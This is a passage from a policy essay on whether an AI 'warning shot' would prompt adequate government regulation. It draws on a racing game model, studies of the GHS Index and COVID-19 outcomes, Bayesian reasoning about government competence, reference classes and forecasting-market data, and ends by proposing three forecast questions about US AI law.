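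Backlash is the only criterion that completely separates the successes from the failures. But it is also the closest to the result, because hostility to a dangerous activity is a large part of what makes a government restrict it. People who know that a restriction followed also tend to remember the hostility. To make much use of backlash, a forecaster would need to measure it beforehand, perhaps with opinion polls.

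The other criteria explain less. Nearly every event was timely and sudden, so those two criteria can't distinguish between the cases. A workable response existed for masks and for limits on virus research, yet governments did not act within three years. Not all the criteria are strictly necessary for governments to act, either. The laboratory accidents were not visceral for most people, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. Y2K involved no surprising event.

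The post, however, is about what would lead governments to stop a profitable technology worldwide, which is a much higher standard than binding action. The end of CFCs is the only outcome of that kind among these cases. An event can also meet all the criteria and still lead to bad decisions, as 9/11 did.

### Would a warning shot slow a race?

Most of the responses in the first table required only one government to act. Limits on the most advanced AI would probably need the agreement of rivals who each fear losing a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a warning shot would have little effect on such a race.

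Two players can each deploy an advanced AI system. The prize is worth V, and deploying first costs I. The system turns out to be safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a catastrophe of size D, whoever deployed it. The player who comes second gets a share S of the prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

- First player: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second player: SπV − (1 − π)D

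A player will want to deploy first once the first payoff exceeds the second, which happens when V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π). The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this threshold, because the catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels out. It does affect whether the first player expects to gain overall, which requires V to be greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because both players would rush to deploy there even though they expect to lose.

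Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1, the catastrophe costs 10, and the second player gets nothing. Each player will race for any prize worth more than 2, even though deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 12. If a warning shot convinces both players that the catastrophe would cost 100, they will still race for any prize above 2, but deployment will be worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 102.

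The race can get worse if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. With the original numbers, a player who gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 40% would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, to stop the rival from going first. A larger catastrophe strengthens that motive, so a warning shot could speed up the race.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions, especially that if one player waits, the other goes ahead, so nobody can choose a world in which neither deploys. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the decision before a race has begun. There, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected cost of a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first, so a frightening event could help. Tan replies that the race is already under way. That may be true, but companies and governments can still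 make their next steps conditional on what their rivals do.

Tan also assumes that a warning shot changes only what people believe about the size of the catastrophe, but an incident like the July attack changes their estimate of its probability more. In the example above, if both players lower their estimate of the chance that the system is safe from 50% to 10%, they will race only for a prize worth more than 10, instead of 2. The warning has some effect, but they are still too willing to race, since deployment is now worthwhile only for a prize above 100. The effect would be larger if the loser could expect a decent share of the prize. By Tan's formula, a guaranteed share of about 45% would remove the reckless racing in the original example. Tan also suggests making a developer post a large sum that it forfeits if it deploys a system without a safety certificate, but acknowledges that no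 one could post enough to cover a global catastrophe.

Tan argues that nuclear weapons were different from AI because a country that held back from a first strike would survive if its rival held back too, and the reason to wait grew stronger as the potential destruction increased. This fits the fact that neither superpower launched an attack in 1962, but it does not explain why they built tens of thousands more warheads afterwards, when each could have held back from building too. The buildup was more like AI development than a first strike would have been, since each side feared what the other would do with a lead. The nuclear record is therefore closer to Tan's prediction for AI than his contrast suggests.

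The more successful treaties gave countries more reason to hold back. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol paid poorer countries to switch from CFCs and threatened to restrict trade with countries that didn't join. An AI agreement would have to give the United States and China a comparable reason to accept second place, which will be difficult as long as each expects the winner to dominate the other.

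## Whether competence in one field predicts competence in another

Kokotajlo replied to Soares that a government can handle one topic well and an easier one badly. This is an empirical claim, and some research bears on it. Political scientists have compared agencies within one government, and public health researchers have checked whether the countries that looked best prepared for a pandemic lost fewer people to COVID-19.

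### What a correlation can show

Suppose someone scores every government on how well it handles epidemics and on how well it regulates banks. General competence affects both scores. It might come from honest officials, a healthy budget or a legislature that can pass laws. Topic-specific competence affects only one score, and might come from a good laboratory or a stubborn bank examiner. If the two parts are independent and matter equally for both topics, the correlation between the scores is

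r = G / (G + T)

where G is the variation between governments in general competence and T is the variation in topic-specific competence. A correlation of 0.8 would mean that the general part explains four fifths of the differences between governments, so a failure on epidemics would be a bad sign for banking. A correlation of 0.1 would make it nearly irrelevant.

Real scores also contain luck and measurement error, which usually lower the correlation. A correlation measures only how governments compare with one another. If AI is harder than banking for every government, all the AI scores fall together and the correlation stays the same. The correlation therefore can't show whether any government will do well enough on AI, which was Soares's main concern.

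### Differences between agencies

In *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem* (2012), the political scientist Daniel Gingerich surveyed about 2,900 public employees at 30 agencies in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile. He picked countries whose bureaucracies had very different reputations, but capacity often differed more between agencies within one country than between the countries' public sectors as a whole. National reputations were also little guide to how agencies with the same job, such as customs services, compared across borders. A single national score for the quality of government can therefore badly misrepresent the relevant agency.

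In *State capacity, bureaucratic politicization, and corruption in the Brazilian State* (2017), Bersch, Praça and Taylor used personnel records on more than 326,000 civil servants, rather than opinions, to rate Brazil's federal agencies on capacity, political autonomy and dominance by a single party. They then related the ratings to corruption. According to Taylor's slides, *State Capacity, Politicization, and Why it Matters in Brazil*, the project covered the 95 most significant agencies and matched their staff with electoral court records. Scholars had long described the Brazilian state as a few islands of excellence surrounded by patronage, and these data let the researchers identify which agencies those were. The contrast may have faded since, as researchers who later surveyed more than 3,000 federal civil servants found smaller differences between policy areas than they had expected.

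In *Patchwork Leviathan*, the sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell studies how a good agency can exist inside a weak state. She argues that skilled people and money achieve little when a poor government spreads them thinly, but can transform an agency when enough of them end up in the same place. Her main evidence comes from Ghana, and the Kellogg Institute lists shorter comparisons with Kenya, Nigeria, China and the 19th-century United States. Because she looked for successes, her work shows that such agencies exist but not how common they are.

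These findings apply only partly to the modern United States. Skilled staff are much less scarce there, and most federal employees work under similar rules, so the gap between the best and worst agencies is probably smaller than in Bolivia, but it is not small. In 2014 Mark Richardson, Joshua Clinton and David Lewis asked thousands of federal executives to rate the skill of other agencies' staff, and the ratings varied widely. In an annual ranking based on surveys of federal employees, NASA came first among large agencies every year from 2012 to 2023, while the Department of Homeland Security was last for much of the 2010s. The ranking measures how staff feel about their workplace, which is a rough guide to how well they do their jobs. COVID-19 is a more direct example of job performance, because in 2020 the same health department sent out faulty test kits and helped run the vaccine programme.

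Research on agencies supports Kokotajlo less than it seems to, however, because it mostly measures how well officials can carry out a policy, whereas Soares complained that governments would not adopt one. NIH, for example, was capable of refusing grants for gain-of-function research. Even a very competent AI agency would achieve little if Congress gave it no powers.

### The country that ranked first

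The Global Health Security (GHS) Index is a more direct test. Two American nonprofits and the research arm of the Economist Group published it in October 2019, weeks before COVID-19 appeared. It scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, using 140 questions that researchers answered from public information. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and later lost more than a million people to COVID-19.

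The index concluded that no country was ready, including the United States, and the American score hid large differences even within health care. GHS Index's later profile, *United States of America* (2021), gives the country 100 points for infection control and 100 for its ability to test and approve new treatments, but only 33.5 for access to health care, compared with a world average of 55.2.

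Some of the high marks were also for things that existed mainly on paper. Devex's *World ‘dangerously unprepared’ for future pandemics, 2021 GHS Index finds* gives the example of the depleted mask stockpile. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped produce the index, points out that South Korea and Thailand had similar capacities and used them far more effectively. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* concludes that capacity is not enough if a country doesn't fully use it. This is a fair defence of the index, but it means that a careful inventory of a government's capacity to deal with epidemics leaves out much of what determines how it will act.

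Early studies found that countries with higher scores had, if anything, more COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (Haider et al., 2020) compared the index and a similar evaluation by the WHO with deaths per million up to July 2020. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82. Their correlations with deaths were weak, and positive rather than negative as expected, at 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO's evaluation.

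The timing of these studies affected their results. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at Britain and the larger countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, better-prepared countries had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 better-prepared countries had lower death rates, with a correlation of −0.55. The virus had reached some well-prepared countries first, which raised their early death rates.

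Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, did a much more thorough analysis, covering 177 countries up to September 2021. They estimated the infections and deaths missing from official figures, then adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude and income, and the share of infected people who died for factors such as age, obesity and smoking. None of the usual preparedness scores had a meaningful relationship with either outcome. About 60% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

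### The study that found a link

A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion for 183 countries. They used excess deaths, the number above what a country would normally expect, because many poorer countries had not recorded most of their COVID-19 deaths. They then calculated how many people would have died in each country if each age group had died at the American rate. Dividing the excess deaths by this number gave a ratio that allows a fair comparison between a country with an older population, such as Italy, and one with a younger population, such as Nigeria.

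Adjusting for age changed the correlation between the index and excess deaths from a weak 0.11 to −0.39, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths. A correlation of that size accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, had also attributed the earlier, puzzling results largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

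There are three reasons for caution about the −0.39. Ledesma and colleagues could not reproduce their result with the WHO's or The Economist's estimates of excess deaths, which rely more on countries' reported deaths. Some of the researchers worked for NTI, as the GHS Index announcement of the study shows. The link also seems to be missing for islands, according to a briefing from PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre. Many islands did well by closing their borders, whatever their score.

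Scores for pandemic preparedness predicted results in a pandemic weakly at best, and they are unlikely to predict results on AI any better. But Soares argued from what governments did after a disaster, which may be a better guide to their future behaviour than a checklist of laboratories and plans. The index's record therefore weakens the case that competence in one field predicts competence in another, but does not refute it.

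### Trust in government and in other people

Bollyky and colleagues did find that infection rates were lower in countries where people trusted their government and one another, and where officials were less corrupt. If trust was the cause, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented about 13% of infections, and doing the same for trust between people might have prevented about 40%. It is quite uncertain that trust was the cause, because countries with little trust also tend to be unequal and corrupt. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found that death rates were also lower in parts of the country where people had more trust in others.

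Public trust seems to be part of a government's general competence, since a government that people believe about vaccines may also find it easier to raise taxes or reform pensions. Trust probably matters less for AI, because controlling an epidemic requires millions of people to stay at home or get vaccinated, whereas rules for the most advanced AI systems would bind only a few companies. Those companies would have to obey a licensing law even if the public distrusted the officials enforcing it, although distrust could make the law harder to pass.

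### The case for a general factor

The best evidence for Soares's side comes from the same study that supported the index. Ledesma and colleagues also compared deaths with a measure of general government effectiveness, which covers the quality of public services and the civil service. Its correlation with deaths was −0.60, compared with −0.39 for the whole index and −0.12 for how often a country had rehearsed its emergency plans. A forecaster in 2019 would have predicted deaths better from how well a country was governed than from its preparations for a pandemic.

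Bollyky and colleagues tested government effectiveness too and found no link with the share of infected people who died. The two results are hard to reconcile, though the studies measured different things. Bollyky and colleagues had adjusted for income and several health conditions, which may have removed much of the advantage of living in a well-governed country.

Other measures of government also move together. The World Bank rates countries on six aspects of governance, including control of corruption, the rule of law and the quality of regulation. Langbein and Knack (2012), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, tested whether these were six different things and concluded that they mostly reflected one broad impression of how well a country is run. Countries that govern well in one respect may tend to govern well in others, but the experts and business people behind the ratings may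 also give a country they admire high marks for everything.

There are good reasons to expect a general factor in American politics in particular. Members of Congress face the same voters on every topic, and those voters reward relief more than prevention. The Senate's 60-vote threshold applies to bills on both viruses and AI. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies deadlock, estimates that Congress at times now fails to act on about three quarters of the prominent issues before it. Deadlock is a powerful shared cause of failure, but even then Congress acts on about a quarter of those issues, and a president can sometimes act without Congress, as the order against Anthropic's models showed.

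Polarisation could be another shared cause. In *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, Rose, Paterra and colleagues found that less polarised countries had fewer excess deaths in the first 100 days after their first case. The estimate was similar after 500 days, but by then it could easily have been due to chance. The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The polarisation data supposedly come from an index of how equally a country distributes its resources, which is not the same as polarisation. In the same analysis, countries with less political risk had more deaths, the reverse of what Ledesma and colleagues found.

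Polarisation affects some topics more than others. It badly damaged the American response to COVID-19 because the parties came to disagree about masks and vaccines. But members of both parties backed the limits on chip exports, and the parties' positions on AI safety may not have hardened yet.

### Why comparing countries does not settle the question

Most of the evidence for a general factor of competence comes from comparing rich countries with poor ones. Denmark does better than Somalia at almost everything, but that doesn't mean Denmark does equally well at everything, or that you can tell from its record on one topic how it will compare with Sweden on another.

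Such comparisons can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the countries in the world are rich and half are poor, and on both epidemics and banking the rich ones average 80 points and the poor ones 40. Within each group, scores on each topic have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a country's score on one topic is unrelated to its score on the other. Once we know whether a country is rich, its record on epidemics therefore doesn't help us predict its record on banking. Yet the correlation across all countries is 0.8, which could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of general competence.

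Something like this seems to have happened with the GHS Index. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly records of deaths. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. Advanced economies had higher average scores in all six parts of the index, so much of the overall pattern came from the difference between the groups. However, a real link is harder to detect in smaller groups, so a modest one among advanced economies remains possible.

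Forecasters of AI policy care mostly about the United States, China and a few other governments with capable officials and plenty of money, so the large gap between rich and poor countries is irrelevant to them. A better test would be to follow the same governments across many unrelated topics and check whether those that did unusually badly on one also did badly on the rest. The American record provides a small, informal version of that test, with uneven results. The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 while failing to replace the masks it had used the year before. Its general competence had hardly changed in a year, so the difference must have come mostly from the topics.

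## How much a forecaster should infer

The uneven American record suggests that a failure in one field should only slightly lower a forecast for another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change once a forecaster has decided how much general competence matters.

### One failure and one success

Suppose governments have either high or low general competence, and a forecaster thinks each equally likely. Highly competent governments respond adequately to warnings more often in every field. The fields have no other connection, so a forecaster who already knew a government's competence would learn nothing about its response in one field from its response in another.

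Under strong transfer, a highly competent government succeeds 70% of the time and the other type only 10%. Under weak transfer, the rates are 50% and 30%. The forecast for AI starts at 40% in both cases but then changes very differently.

| Forecast for AI | Strong transfer | Weak transfer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 40% |
| After one failure in another field | 25% | 38% |
| After that failure and one success in a further field | 52% | 41% |

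The steps under strong transfer are as follows.

1. The starting forecast averages the two types: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40.
2. A highly competent government fails 30% of the time and the other type 90%. After one failure, the chance that this government is highly competent is (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.25.
3. The forecast for AI becomes 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.25.
4. After a success as well, the chance of high competence is (0.25 × 0.70) / (0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 0.70.
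5. The forecast becomes 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.52.

Under weak transfer, the same steps take the chance of high competence from 50% to about 42% and then to 54%. The forecast hardly moves because the two types do not differ much. Both forecasts end above 40%, by 12 points under strong transfer and by about one point under weak transfer. They do so because successes are rarer than failures in this example, so a success is stronger evidence than a failure.

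A forecaster who treats the failure after COVID-19 as strong evidence about AI must also treat successes elsewhere, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, as strong evidence. Likewise, an optimist who dismisses COVID-19 as a single case in an unrelated field can't take much comfort from the Montreal Protocol.

In a model like the one in this example, the first failure lowers the forecast by a share equal to the correlation between results in two fields. That correlation is 0.375 under strong transfer and about 0.04 under weak transfer. With a correlation of 0.1, one failure would lower the forecast from 40% to 36%.

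A mixed record is also evidence for weak transfer. The chance of a failure in one given field and a success in another is 15% under strong transfer and 23% under weak transfer. A forecaster who initially gave the two equal odds should now put about 60% on weak transfer.

Pessimists do have one good reason to weight failures and successes differently. Almost any government can succeed at an easy task, so success is weak evidence of competence, while failure is a bad sign. Suppose highly competent governments fail at an easy task 5% of the time and other governments 25%. Under strong transfer to AI, one such failure lowers the forecast from 40% to 20%, while a success raises it only to about 44%. Soares thought restricting gain-of-function research was an easy task, and someone who agrees with him should take the failure there seriously and largely ignore Y2K. But the same reasoning makes success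 at a hard task very good news. It also requires judging a task's difficulty independently of its outcome, and the gain-of-function restrictions met more resistance than Soares had expected.

### Failing at the easier task

The argument that governments failed at an easier task has a stricter form that needs no probabilities. It assumes that all tasks can be ranked by difficulty on one scale, that each government has a single level of ability, and that a government succeeds exactly when its ability at least equals the task's difficulty. A government that fails to restrict virus research then has too little ability for that task or any harder one, so if AI is harder, the government is certain to fail at that too.

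This scale fails if a government clearly succeeds at a harder task but fails at an easier one, because no single number for ability can fit both results. The United States did this when it passed Dodd-Frank but failed to replace its masks. Non-proliferation may be another example, though the American government could have been more capable in 1968 than in 2020. Someone could also defend the scale by classing every task that governments fail at as hard, but it would then be useless for prediction, because nobody would know how hard AI was to control until governments had tried.

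Without the scale, only the looser version of the argument remains. In that version, the difficulty of AI and the failure on COVID-19 affect the forecast separately.

If AI is so hard that each type is only a quarter as likely to succeed at it as in the strong-transfer example, the rates become 17.5% and 2.5%, and the starting forecast drops from 40% to 10%. The failure on COVID-19 then lowers the forecast to about 6%, and adding a success elsewhere raises it to 13%. The difficulty of the task thus lowers the forecast by 30 percentage points, and the COVID-19 failure lowers it by fewer than four. Most of the disagreement between Soares and his critics should therefore be about what governments would have to do about AI, as Bensinger implied when he called the pessimistic conclusion overdetermined.

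A forecaster can easily count the difficulty of AI twice. Someone who starts at 10% because AI is such a hard problem has already allowed for that difficulty, and should not lower the forecast again because governments failed at something easier. That failure should change the forecast only as evidence of how competent governments are.

### Choosing the comparison cases

In a related online debate, one researcher challenged optimists to give a theory that explained why governments still funded gain-of-function research and also predicted that they would respond helpfully to advanced AI. If the answer was that such decisions are mostly chance, he wanted to see more cases and a base rate for how often governments had acted in similar situations. Another participant thought it strange to be confident based on one analogy without checking others or explaining why that one mattered most. Both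 points are reasonable, and both call for a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases.

A third participant thought that the United States was already treating AI differently from virology. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, a far more disruptive measure than any it had taken on viruses. The restrictions show that officials take AI seriously. But they were meant to hold back a rival, so they are a form of non-proliferation and little evidence of whether the United States would limit its own companies.

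A forecaster should write down the rule for including cases before counting results, and base it on features that plausibly affect the outcome. For the AI incidents of 2026, the obvious features are that powerful interests oppose regulation and that nobody was badly hurt. The sixteen older cases compared earlier give these rates.

| Reference class | Cases | Binding action within two years |
|---|---|---|
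| All the older cases | 16 | 9 (56%) |
| Strong opposed interests | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| Strong opposed interests and little harm | 5 | 1 (20%) |

The narrowest class resembles AI most, but it has only five cases. Its one success is the test ban after the Cuban missile crisis, which did not curb the arms race. The Montreal Protocol came four months after the two-year limit, and counting it as a success would double the rate from 20% to 40%. Bear Stearns counts as a failure only because Lehman Brothers collapsed before Congress had much time to act.

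One way to balance relevance against sample size is to add a few imaginary cases from the broad class to the five real ones. Adding four at the broad class's rate of 56% gives an estimate of (1 + 4 × 0.56) / (5 + 4), or about 36%. The number four is a judgement. A forecaster who doubts that the five cases resemble AI should add more, and one who thinks only the strength of the industry matters should add fewer.

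The list of cases is biased because people forget disasters that governments prevented. When a government acts on a warning and prevents the harm, there is no anniversary or inquiry, and critics may later decide that there was no danger. Suppose governments received 100 warnings and acted on 40. If people remember a quarter of the warnings that governments heeded and three quarters of those they ignored, they will remember 10 successes and 45 failures. Governments will appear to have acted on 18% of warnings when they acted on 40%.

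Forgetting the warnings that governments ignored without harm has the opposite effect, and it is hard to know which bias is larger. A better sample would come from lists that officials made before anyone knew the outcomes. For example, Britain has published a register of national risks since 2008, so a researcher could check what ministers did about every entry in an old edition.

### Forecasts of AI warning shots

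Some people have made numerical forecasts about AI warning shots, but seldom about how governments would respond. The most careful attempts come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 21 experts on AI and other extreme risks. They asked which events would most change each person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

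The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. They measured each question's "value of information", which is how much learning the answer would change someone's estimate on average. A question about a dramatic but almost impossible event scores poorly, as does one about a likely event that would change nobody's mind. The best questions became the nodes, or branching points, of a tree of possible futures.

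Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the one that ranked highest for both experts and superforecasters was about a warning shot in which AI systems deprive many people in a country of basic freedoms or services. They might, for instance, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. The experts put the chance at 37% on average, and the superforecasters at 16%.

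Such an event would nearly double the experts' estimate of extinction risk, from 17% to about 32%. The superforecasters started at only 0.25%, and their estimates would rise thirteenfold on average, but almost all of that increase comes from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and thought it would multiply the risk by 100. The other seven would, on average, leave their estimates unchanged. The expert figures are no more reliable, because only four to six experts answered each question in the main survey, and five answered this one.

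The event would reveal that AI was more dangerous than these five experts had thought, but it could also provoke governments into acting. The experts evidently expected the bad news to outweigh the response, so the warning would make them more pessimistic. A member of the research team later suggested that this kind of event might be unusually hard to recover from, or unlikely to prompt the right reaction.

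FRI got the opposite result in another study. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics work together for eight weeks in 2023. The researchers asked both groups about an escalating series of warning shots that killed many people or did enormous damage. According to the same team member, the worried group would have lowered its estimate of the risk after such a series, mainly because it expected society to react. The sceptics would have raised theirs only from 0.10% to 0.25%. The worried group overlapped heavily with the experts in the tree study, so either the kind of warning shot matters a lot or the samples were too small to show anything.

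The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse, also fell during the project, from 25% to 20%. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Hardly any binding rules existed in the spring of 2023, so they were responding to visible action and public concern, and they probably gave these too much credit. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups disagreed about how well society would respond to dangers from AI, so better evidence about this could narrow the gap between them.

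In the FRI question that comes closest to measuring whether a response is adequate, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, by 2050, AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people and a panel of experts will then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. This figure combines the chance of the disaster with the chance of a poor response to it, so it can't be used as a forecast of government failure. If the superforecasters gave the disaster a 10% chance, the 6% implies a 60% chance that the response would fail, but if they gave it a 30% chance, the implied chance of failure is only 20%.

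Public forecasts on the same questions vary widely. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which repeats the warning-shot question, stood at 7.9% in January 2025 with 16 forecasters. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, it stood at 34% in December 2025, but only five people had traded. In May 2026, another Manifold market, *Conditional on the following events, before 2100*, gave a 66% chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity if a catastrophe has occurred and the response was insufficient, and a 4% chance otherwise. Only two people had traded in it, so the difference reflects little more than their opinions.

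During the 2022 debate over Soares's post, a participant linked to a prediction market that gave a 7% chance of some prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* had a somewhat stricter condition, that one event make at least two major AI developers sharply change course and put much more effort into making AI systems safe. Its probability was 16% in April 2025 and 18% that December, several months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic is not among the organisations it lists, so even a complete change of course there would not have counted.

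Both markets are about researchers and companies. Manifold's *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously* is closer to the question of an adequate response, and in November 2025 traders put the chance of this being true by the end of 2026 at 23%. The market's creator expected a positive answer to require leading companies to acknowledge the risk openly, and some progress on stopping a single reckless developer, perhaps through an international organisation. But he would decide the result himself after hearing from safety researchers, so traders had to predict his opinion as well as what would happen.

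### Three questions about AI law

A forecast would be more useful if it separated visible action, binding action and an adequate response into three questions. Each needs a date and a rule that a stranger could use to determine the answer. The three questions below are about the United States, and their starting numbers are rough estimates that readers may well want to change.

**Visible action.** By 31 July 2027, will a House or Senate committee approve a bill that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious safety incidents to the federal government? The answer is yes if the official record of Congress lists a committee vote in favour. Hearings are certain to happen, so a question about them would be pointless. A committee vote is harder to get, though it binds nobody. The chance is perhaps 50%. Democrats will control every committee and many want such a bill, but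 they have not settled which committees will write it.

**Binding action.** On 31 July 2028, two years after the July attack, will those developers have a legal duty to report serious safety incidents to a federal agency, with penalties for failing to? The duty must be in force by then, but it can come from Congress or from an agency using existing powers.

It matters whether a forecast is about rules being passed or being in force, because a law can pass years before its requirements apply. After hackers caused the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration took about three weeks to order pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. Congress passed a wider reporting law for critical infrastructure in March 2022, but the responsible agency did not publish even draft rules until 2024.

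The reference classes gave a probability of about 36% for binding action within two years. The estimate for this question should be lower, perhaps 20%, because it requires one particular kind of rule, the president has resisted new regulation, and five months have already passed.

A forecaster can ask whether the American response to AI risk will be adequate on 31 December 2030, judged by three conditions. A federal agency must have the legal power to stop the release of a dangerous AI model, its budget must be at least as large after inflation as in its first full year, and most members of an expert panel must agree that American measures are in proportion to the danger. The budget test checks whether the response has lasted. The panel is needed because nobody can measure proportion directly, and the forecaster should name its members in advance so that nobody can pick friendly judges later.

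Of the twelve earlier cases with binding action, three (25%) reached an adequate level, or four (33%) if we count Dodd-Frank, which came close. Multiplying these rates by the 20% for binding action gives 5% to 7%. Adding a little for laws that don't start with incident reports would bring the result near Kokotajlo's 10%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, but critics can use the calculation to show exactly which number they think is wrong.

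The forecaster should also decide in advance what would change each number. The size of the change should depend on how much more likely an observation is if the answer turns out to be yes than if it turns out to be no. Suppose another Senate hearing has a 95% chance if a reporting duty is on its way and a 90% chance if it is not. A hearing then raises the 20% forecast to only 21%. Suppose a bipartisan committee vote has an 80% chance if the duty is on its way and a 20% chance if it is not. That vote would raise the same 20% forecast to 50%.

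| Observation | Committee vote by July 2027 | Reporting duty by July 2028 | Adequate response in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hearings and voluntary pledges | Slightly up | Almost no change | No change |
| Leading Republicans sponsor a reporting bill | Up | Well up | Slightly up |
| The Super Intelligence Force proposes compulsory reporting in February 2027 | Up | Well up | Slightly up |
| The force proposes only voluntary measures | Slightly down | Down | Slightly down |
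| An AI incident disrupts daily life | Up | Up | Could go either way |
| More incidents that harm nobody, with no new rules | No change | Slightly down | Down |
| Officials block a release because a company's tests were unsafe | Slightly up | Up | Well up |

An incident that people notice in their own lives should move forecasts more than a technically impressive one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* contrasts the Colonial Pipeline attack, which led to panic buying of fuel although the hackers never touched the pipeline's controls, with more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid that few people outside the security world remember. The paper also warns that people could come to accept steady cyberattacks as normal. Each new harmless incident without a response should therefore make a forecaster a little more pessimistic about government action, even though it adds to the evidence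 of danger.

A disaster would not guarantee a better response, so its effect on the last question is uncertain. In their online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that politicians might use a minor AI catastrophe to ban superintelligence, much as officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September. They add that people in several governments would need to be prepared beforehand. A forecaster can check for such people before the next incident by counting the legislators who have signed on to a specific bill. If the number grows, the forecaster should raise the forecasts for both binding action and an adequate response.
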